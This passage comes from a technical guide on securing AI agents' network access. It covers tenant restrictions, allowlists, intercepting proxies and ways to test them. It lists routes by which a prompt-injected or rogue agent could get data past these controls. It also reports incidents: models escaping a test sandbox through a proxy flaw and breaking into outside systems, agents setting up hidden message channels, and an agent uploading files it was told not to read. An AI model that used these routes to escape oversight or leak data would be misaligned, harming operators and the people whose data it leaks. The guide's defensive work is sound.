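That may matter less than it seems, because the account is usually fixed in advance. Either the user signs in to the service, or an owner stores a key that everyone using the connector shares. Claude requests an action and the stored credential determines the account, much as in credential injection. If a document contained an attacker's key, Claude would have no obvious way to use it unless the tool accepts a credential as an input. The larger risk is what a prompt-injected agent can do through the connector with the approved account.

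Local MCP servers are less constrained. Anthropic moved them out of the virtual machine partly because some need to work with programs on the user's computer, such as databases. It treats them like any other software the user installs and leaves administrators to decide which to allow. Disabling them closes the route, but Claude can then no longer use tools that must run on the user's computer.

Companies can also run Claude Desktop with models hosted by another provider, such as Amazon or Google. In that version, the app checks each page that Cowork fetches directly against the allowlist, and the model can't attach a credential to the request. But Anthropic lists several other exceptions:

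- The allowlist doesn't cover connections to MCP servers.
- A command-line tool that a plugin adds to the Cowork sandbox can reach whatever hosts the plugin declares.
- In coding sessions, local MCP servers run outside the sandbox and can reach any host the company's network permits.
- On Windows, the shell commands in coding sessions have no sandbox either.

A company gateway might catch some of this traffic, but Anthropic notes that the app, the agent and the sandboxed shell don't all find the company's proxy in the same way, so one setting may not cover all three. The strictest configuration removes the web tools and leaves the allowlist empty. The agent can still edit local files, run code on them and call the MCP servers the company provides, so the operator still has to decide which servers to trust.

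### Services that don't identify a tenant

GitHub has one of the more thorough tenant restrictions. Its header covers the website, access tokens used with the API, and Git over HTTPS. But GitHub offers the restriction only to enterprises that manage their users' accounts, so an operator with an ordinary account can't use it.

Even for those enterprises, the header doesn't cover Codespaces, GitHub's hosted development environments, or Git over SSH, a different encrypted protocol that doesn't carry the header. GitHub advises companies to block the endpoints for both entirely. Blocking SSH should cause little disruption, because Git still works over HTTPS, but Codespaces has no such substitute. To control traffic from the automated jobs that GitHub runs on its own machines, a company has to set up private networking.

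When the header works, it also blocks the personal accounts that developers often use to contribute to open-source projects. GitHub suggests exempting those developers or giving them a separate network without the header. The account check would not apply to an agent on that network.

Some services, such as Google Forms, accept data from people who have no account. Skyhigh Security's *Tenant Restrictions in Microsoft O365*, a proxy maker's guide, warns that Microsoft's header doesn't block anonymous access to Teams meetings, SharePoint files or other resources that require no sign-in. The proxy adds the header to sign-in requests, which anonymous visitors don't make.

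Microsoft can block anonymous access to Forms, SharePoint files and Teams meetings through its data plane protection. A company's own proxy can't apply this protection, and Microsoft still describes it as a preview. To stop anonymous access to personal OneDrive accounts, Microsoft suggests blocking the domain at the proxy. All of these blocks also affect legitimate work, since staff may need to open a customer's shared link or join a partner's meeting as a guest.

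Tokens issued elsewhere also get past checks made only at sign-in. In July 2026, Microsoft's network service still made checks after sign-in only for Microsoft Graph, according to the tracker *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026).

Many services have no feature for restricting which accounts can be used. For the version of Claude Desktop that uses another provider's models, Anthropic warns that if many organisations share an allowed host, the agent's shell can reach it with any account's credentials. The Cowork leak was one case of this problem, and its fix covers only Anthropic's own API.

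The operator can write a similar check for each shared service or remove the service from the allowlist. Removal is more certain and takes no maintenance, but it is also the most disruptive remedy if the agent's job depends on that service.

### The approved tenant can pass data on

Suppose an agent uploads the confidential sales report to its operator's own account at files.example.com. The account check correctly allows the upload. The agent then creates a link that anyone can open, or invites a stranger to the folder. This request carries the same approved credential, so the check allows it too.

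The credential identifies the sender but not the recipient. Sometimes the recipient appears elsewhere in the request, such as in the address line of an email or an invitation. A proxy that can parse the service's format could read it there and apply a second rule.

In other cases the request doesn't mention a recipient, so a proxy can't work out from that request alone who will eventually read the data, even if it decrypts every byte. If an employee shared a folder with a supplier last year, the supplier can read anything the agent uploads there, but the upload looks the same as one to a private folder. A code repository may be public or private, and that setting is stored on the server. Someone can also share a file a week after the agent uploads it.

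Microsoft describes three types of settings that work independently. Tenant restrictions govern outside accounts that use outside apps, outbound settings govern the company's own accounts when they use outside apps, and inbound settings govern outside accounts that use the company's apps. A company can therefore block every outside account on its network from using outside apps and still let its own accounts work in another organisation's tenant, or let guests into its own tenant.

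OpenAI found that a shared account can also connect agents that were supposed to work separately. In May 2026, agents in its research environment used a common login for an internal package server to leave messages and files for one another, without exploiting any flaw. After the server was compromised and failed in early July, OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads and restricted the requests agents could make, but within days agents had found another way to exchange messages through the server. None of this required sending anything to an outsider's account. Separate logins would help only if the server also prevented agents from accessing one another's files.

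#### Recipient rules, read-only access and approval

An operator can restrict recipients at the service, for example by turning off public links or allowing invitations only to a list of known partners. The service has the information needed to enforce such a rule, including who can already read a folder. The drawback is delay, since an agent can't send a quotation to a new customer until someone adds that customer to the list.

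A proxy can enforce a rougher version by permitting uploads and refusing requests that share files. Vercel supports this with rules based on a request's method and path. The operator lists the acceptable requests and ends with a rule that refuses everything else. Without that last rule, a request that matches no rule still goes to the allowed domain. The operator also has to learn each service's API, and this approach fails if the service uses the same path for private and public writes.

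Read-only access prevents an agent from sharing, messaging or posting. Anthropic observes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to a live system. The limit holds only if the service enforces it through the account's permissions, because even a request to fetch a page can carry data. The agent can still prepare the sales report, but a person has to deliver it.

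Human approval is a compromise. By default, Anthropic requires Team and Enterprise users to approve, for each task, any connector tool that can write. Cowork treats a tool as able to write unless its connector labels it read-only. Most custom connectors don't label their tools, so users also get prompts for harmless reads, and people refuse less often as prompts accumulate.

Approval should still work better here than it would have in the Cowork attack, because an unfamiliar email address in a prompt is easier to notice than a wrong API key. But Claude's Research feature, which runs long searches across many sources, can use connector tools without asking for approval, so Anthropic advises users to disable tools that can write before starting a Research session.

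### When an approved server or the proxy becomes the way out

An approved server can make further connections, which the mediator never handles. The first premise then fails even though the agent used the proxy. Anthropic closed one such route in Cowork by blocking server-side fetches, but each approved server may have others.

In October 2026 the security startup AIR reported that an agent in Vercel Sandbox could use a weakness in certificate handling to make an approved server pass data to an attacker's server. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weakness, and that AIR said Vercel needed time to find a patch.

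TLS interception might help with this one. For an ordinary allowed domain, Vercel's firewall forwards the encrypted connection without terminating it, so the server processes whatever the agent sends while setting up the connection. An intercepting proxy makes its own connection to the server and need not pass on the agent's certificate. That should protect the server, provided the proxy itself handles certificates safely, but this is an inference from how interception works and would need testing. The operator would also have to decrypt traffic to every allowed domain, with all the risks of a careless proxy.

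The most serious case so far involved no outside attacker. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that in July 2026 its models left an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a package proxy they were allowed to use. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for solutions to the test. JFrog, which makes the proxy, has fixed the flaw, according to Fortune (2026).

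OpenAI's design was stricter than most allowlists. The models could install software only through an internal server, so they did not need direct access to public package registries. OpenAI says this was meant to reduce outside access and make installations more reliable. An account check at that server would have made little difference. In the earlier runs OpenAI had given the agents a valid login, and the later escape depended on a flaw in the software.

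Once the agents had reached the internet, they used credentials that other people had accidentally exposed, including those for one account they used as a relay and another they used to store data. Tenant binding is meant to block such foreign credentials, but the traffic had already bypassed the controls that could have enforced it.

The circumstances were unusual because OpenAI was measuring how well the models could attack computer systems and had turned off safeguards that its public products use. An office agent is much less likely to search for an unknown flaw in its own proxy. But an attacker who controls an agent might give it a known flaw to exploit, so every service that the sandbox can reach needs to be secured as carefully as the sandbox.

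OpenAI has since been reducing the approved destinations and isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach. High-risk workloads can't connect to the internet directly or through another system, except through a cached service for workflows that need it. A separate layer of network controls outside the sandbox is meant to keep working if an inner layer fails. OpenAI acknowledged that its first emergency controls slowed its research.

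The proxy can also leak the keys it is supposed to protect. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) describes a flaw that could make Docker's sandbox software send a developer's real key to an attacker. The researcher Payton Kennedy found that the software recorded the destinations the developer had approved but didn't check them again when a third-party add-on changed. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November.

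The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic. The logs didn't show that the proxy had added a key to the request. Credential injection had kept the keys away from the agent, as intended, but it relied on the proxy to send them to the right place. An operator can limit the harm by giving each key few permissions. GitHub also lets an enterprise accept requests only from listed network addresses, which makes a stolen key much less useful elsewhere. Staff and agents then have to connect from those addresses.

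### Remaining routes and their remedies

The costs below are mostly inferences from what each remedy blocks.

| Class | Example | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device or session outside the network | A laptop using Claude for Government from elsewhere | Route managed devices through the proxy; turn off cloud sessions | Remote work depends on the proxy, and scheduled tasks need a running computer |
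| Name lookups | A Vercel policy that allows only address ranges | Restrict lookups to listed domains, or block all traffic | The agent can't fetch anything the operator didn't foresee |
| Tools outside the mediator | Cowork's local MCP servers and remote connectors | Disable local servers; limit connectors' permissions | The agent loses tools, such as access to local databases |
| No tenant check on some routes | GitHub over SSH | Block the endpoint or remove the service | Work that depends on it stops |
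| Anonymous writing | Microsoft Forms | Block anonymous access | Staff can't use some links and meetings from partners |
| Sharing by the approved tenant | A public link to the sales report | Recipient rules, read-only access or approval | New recipients wait, or a person delivers the work |
| Approved server passes data on | Vercel Sandbox; OpenAI's package proxy | Allow fewer services, isolate them and add a separate layer of control | Slower work and more infrastructure |
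| Mediator sends a key to the wrong place | Docker Sandboxes | Update the software, verify destinations on every run and limit each key | More approvals and more keys to manage |

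## How can an operator check that the mediation works?

To learn whether a control works, the operator has to attempt something the control should refuse. An agent's ordinary work shows only that the mediator lets legitimate requests through. If the mediator stopped refusing anything, that work would continue as before and nobody would complain.

### How controls fail without anyone noticing

Equifax, the credit-reporting company, had a device that decrypted web traffic for its intrusion detection tools. The device's certificate expired in January 2016. By default, the device then passed traffic through without decrypting it, so the website kept working but the detection tools received only encrypted data. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach*, the company didn't renew the certificate for 19 months, so it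 couldn't see data leaving during the cyberattack. It had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. If the device had blocked traffic when its certificate expired, someone would probably have noticed the same day.

Other mistakes are just as easy to miss. A proxy that skips certificate validation still loads every genuine website. A proxy that adds a tenant restriction header without replacing the client's still works for clients that don't send their own. Microsoft's *Control egress*, which documents sandboxes in its Azure cloud, describes a setting that can disable an allowlist. Traffic inspection has three levels, and only "Full" enforces rules that deny traffic. An operator who chooses a lower level to decrypt less traffic can therefore write a correct policy that blocks nothing.

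Anthropic made a more basic mistake when testing its models' hacking skills. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes test machines that Anthropic and an outside partner both believed were offline. A misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet, and Claude models used the connection to break into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incident was in April, but nobody discovered the open connection until July. Anthropic says careful validation of every internet path beforehand would have helped to reveal it. The company now asks outside evaluators to verify the network configuration before every evaluation (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

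### Test the control, not the model

A model's refusal can hide a missing control. In *Five Questions, Five Drills*, Wiggers (2026) asked an insurance-claims agent on Microsoft's Foundry platform to open a salary file that it had no permission to read. The model declined. Wiggers then had the test program try to read the file directly, and the storage service returned a 403 error. Only the 403 error is evidence that the permissions work, because the model might comply with a differently worded request.

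Wiggers also removed the agent's access to its own files during a run and tried to read them every ten seconds. Six more reads succeeded before the service began to refuse them after 60 seconds. According to Microsoft's documentation, such changes can take up to ten minutes to take effect. An operator who tests a new rule immediately may get a misleading result. Withdrawing permissions also can't be relied on to stop a leak at once. To do that, Wiggers recommends a control in the path of the request, such as a gateway that can refuse everything a particular agent sends.

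These tests cover only the routes someone thought of. Anthropic also asks its outside evaluators to have the model itself examine the sandbox's configuration for a way out and then try to escape. The evaluators should supervise the model closely, keep it off the internet and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. A successful escape identifies a route to close, though a failed attempt doesn't prove that the sandbox is secure.

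### Does the proxy refuse bad certificates?

CISA's warning, issued in March 2017 by the US government's response team US-CERT, recommends checking interception with BadSSL, a public website of certificate tests. An administrator visits the tests from a client with a direct connection and notes which ones it refuses. The same client should also refuse all of those when it connects through the proxy. If one of them loads, the proxy has accepted a certificate that the client would have rejected.

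US-CERT calls this a minimum. An administrator can also use the site to check whether the proxy accepts outdated protocol versions or weak ciphers, which the client can't detect itself.

The advice was written for offices, so an operator who applies it to an agent's proxy should watch for some ways to get a false pass:

- **The client is too lenient.** A command-line tool may accept certificates that a browser would refuse, so a current browser makes a better standard for comparison.
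- **The allowlist blocks the test site.** Every bad certificate then appears to fail as it should, although the proxy never examined any of them. The operator has to allow the site for the test and confirm that a page with a good certificate loads.
- **The proxy doesn't decrypt the test site.** Cowork's proxy decrypts only traffic to Anthropic's API, so the client would receive BadSSL's certificates directly and reject them itself. To test a proxy like this, the operator needs a test server that presents a faulty certificate for the domain the proxy does decrypt.

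The operator should repeat the check after each update, since one of Cisco's appliances began to accept certificates that its previous version had blocked.

### Does the service refuse the wrong tenant?

The documentation for Claude for Government gives three tests of its tenant restriction. The administrator doesn't need an account with another agency, because the tests change the proxy's list of permitted tenants and keep the same account:

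| Test | Tenant on the proxy's list | What the tester does | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | One the agency doesn't own | Signs in to the agency's own tenant, or calls the API directly | A refusal page at sign-in, or a 403 error from the API |
| Normal access | The agency's own | Repeats the request | Success |
| Header replacement | One the agency doesn't own | Sends a header from the client that names the agency's own tenant | A 403 error |

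The last test catches a proxy that appends its header instead of replacing the client's. A 403 means the service received only the proxy's value, a 400 means it received both headers, and a 200 (success) means the client's value got through and the restriction failed.

The service also returns a 400 if the proxy's list contains an invalid ID, such as one with capital letters. The tester can rule out this cause if the block test has already returned a 403 with the same ID. A 403 can have other causes too, so Anthropic's API responses include an error code that identifies a tenant restriction.

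During two of the tests, the proxy locks everyone behind it out of their own tenant, so it makes sense to run them before the wider rollout, as the documentation suggests. The tests cover only a browser and a direct API call. The restriction also applies to Claude Code and the Microsoft 365 add-ins, but a successful browser test doesn't show that those programs send their traffic through the proxy.

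Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a similar procedure for Cowork, where the proxy itself checks the credential against the session's token. An equivalent test would be to send a request with a key from a second account that the tester owns. The key has to be valid, because Anthropic's servers would reject a made-up one even if the proxy let it through.

### Does the allowlist block anything?

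Microsoft Foundry has two modes for testing an allowlist. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) gives the example of an invoice agent that needs one finance service and one vendor service. The operator lists the exact hostname of each and denies everything else. The policy is part of the agent's hosting configuration, so it doesn't depend on every library in the agent's code checking its own destinations.

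In Audit mode, the operator observes which destinations the agent contacts in a test environment. This can reveal a service that someone forgot to list or an unexpected connection. It covers only the tasks the agent performs during the test, so it may miss a service needed once a month. Audit mode also can't show that the policy stops anything, because it doesn't enforce the policy.

Imam recommends testing enforced mode with a permitted call and a deliberately denied one. If the denied call fails while the permitted one succeeds, the policy is active and the network connection is working. Foundry separately allows the connections its own platform needs, even when the policy denies all other traffic. In September 2026 these controls were a preview that Microsoft did not intend for production use.

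Databricks' *Manage network policies for serverless egress control* describes a similar "dry-run" mode for the company's data platform, which logs violations without blocking them. An operator can turn it on for some products and not others, so one part of a system may enforce the policy while another only logs violations. The guide therefore advises operators to try reaching restricted destinations from different kinds of workload.

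With these modes, someone may forget to turn enforcement on. The agent then works normally while the log fills with violations that nothing has stopped. Attempting one call that the policy forbids would reveal this, because the call would go through.

A connection may fail because the destination is offline, so the operator still needs to check whether the policy blocked it. In Azure's sandboxes, the network audit records whether the policy allowed or denied each attempt.

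Cowork's original allowlist would probably have passed all of these tests. If other people also have accounts on an allowed domain, the operator has to test whether the mediation checks which account a request uses.

### What can the logs reveal?

Azure's network audit lists the time, host and decision for each connection, and operators can also retrieve the request's method and path. These records are enough to find an unexpected destination, but in a case like Cowork's, the log would show an allowed request to a normal function of an approved host.

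Anthropic says that when the log contains only an authorised call, there is "no after-the-fact signal to find". It therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model receives them, even though this adds delay and misses some attacks.

That may be too pessimistic for a proxy that decrypts requests. Such a proxy could record which account each request used, or a short code derived from the key, so that an operator could see an upload to a stranger's account. A proxy that can recognise an unapproved key should refuse it, but the record would still help an operator who runs the proxy in audit mode or wants to know whether the check has stopped working. The record wouldn't help if the agent used the approved account to share a file with an outsider.

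An audit log can mark a request as "allowed" even when the policy never checked it. Treasure AI's *Network Policy*, the documentation for another agent product, describes a connector that makes its requests outside the agent's sandbox, where the policy doesn't apply. Those requests still appear in the audit log as allowed, so an auditor could easily take them as evidence that the policy covers the connector.

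#### Looking for planted data

Intercepted traffic can reveal transfers that the user can't see on the screen. Roy and Narang's *AI Agent Governance* describes how a researcher called Cereblab intercepted traffic from Grok Build, a coding agent, and found that it was uploading the user's code repository in the background while it worked on the task. In a test on a 12 GB repository, the agent had sent about 5.1 GiB when the recording ended and was still uploading. The upload included files that the agent had been told not to read. According to Cereblab's timeline, the developer turned off these uploads on 13 July 2026.

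Cereblab had planted fake secrets in the repository, and they appeared unmasked in the traffic. An operator can test a proxy the same way. There is no legitimate reason for a unique made-up string to leave the sandbox, so a match is almost certainly a real leak, whereas ordinary content filters raise many false alarms. Anthropic did something similar after its phishing exercise, when employees discussed the working prompt in a chat that some internal agents could read. The company added a marker to the conversation so it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. But a search for the exact string will miss a copy that the agent has encoded.

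#### Choosing which logs to read

Even a large review can miss relevant records. Anthropic first searched 141,006 evaluation runs for unintended internet access. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for an outside evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

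It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Few operators have the resources for a review on that scale. Attempting one connection from each test machine would have taken far less work and could have revealed the problem before the models did.

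### Isolation can also shut out the company's monitoring

Many companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious programs and file access. This software could detect that Cowork's virtual machine was running, but the isolation that contained the agent's code also prevented the software from inspecting the programs inside.

Companies' security teams asked Anthropic about this when they evaluated Cowork. Anthropic's partial remedy is to let administrators export event logs from Cowork and read them afterwards. It acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. EDR software might stop a suspicious program before it finishes, while an exported log can only help explain what happened. The log may not even help explain a leak that happened through an authorised call to an approved service.

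This makes the account check more important in Cowork than on an ordinary computer. If the check fails, the company has little else that could detect the leak in progress. Anthropic advises developers of similar products to plan early for this discussion with customers.

### What inspection costs the operator

#### Plain text in one place

Waked and colleagues point out that a company's interception appliance may handle traffic for hundreds or thousands of clients, so a flaw in one device exposes all of them. The National Security Agency has also warned about this concentration of readable traffic. A proxy for one agent's sandbox exposes much less, but sending the logs from every sandbox to a central store creates a similar target for attackers.

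Logs of complete requests can do harm even if the proxy is secure, because they probably contain working keys and customer data. Roy and Narang note that when a credential leaks, the security team may have to investigate every system that accepts it, and that when personal data leaks, European law can require the organization to notify regulators. For most checks, the operator needs only the destination, the account and the decision, so the proxy can discard the request body after inspecting it.

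#### Broken applications and exceptions

Citrix's *Network policies*, a guide to the company's developer workspaces, warns that policies that restrict or inspect traffic can stop some applications from working, and recommends them only for experienced administrators. Even Citrix's default monitoring policy drops some kinds of traffic, though it allows most.

When a strict policy causes errors, operators usually add an exception. On Databricks, one part of the interface shows errors under a strict policy until the operator allows six domains. One of them is github.com, which Claude Code's sandbox documentation names as broad enough to allow exfiltration. An operator who only wants to clear an error may therefore open a route for private data to leak.

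Operators can also exempt traffic from decryption. Aviatrix's *VCA for Azure AI Foundry Agents*, a vendor brief on controlling agents' traffic, requires a version of the company's software that can decrypt traffic selectively, rule by rule. Traffic to an exempted destination also skips the account check.

Exceptions are likely to accumulate, because someone notices when a missing exception breaks an application, but an unnecessary one causes no visible problem. An operator can limit this by giving each exception an owner and an expiry date, and by using the network log to find exceptions that no agent has used for months.

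The proxy needs maintenance too. To avoid Equifax's mistake, the operator can set the proxy to block traffic it can't inspect, and arrange a warning before its certificate expires. The drawback of blocking is that a fault in the proxy stops every agent behind it.

#### Staff privacy

Inspecting an agent's traffic means inspecting some of what employees tell the agent. At Uber, for example, human analysts examine some flagged sessions, which include the user's prompts. An employee who asks an office agent to help with a medical form or a complaint about a manager may not expect a colleague in security to read the request.

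A proxy confined to the agent's sandbox doesn't intercept the employee's own browsing, but a company-wide gateway may. An account check is also less intrusive than a content filter, because it needs to read only the credential, not the document. To keep that advantage, the operator has to keep the document out of the logs and limit who can turn on fuller recording when something goes wrong.
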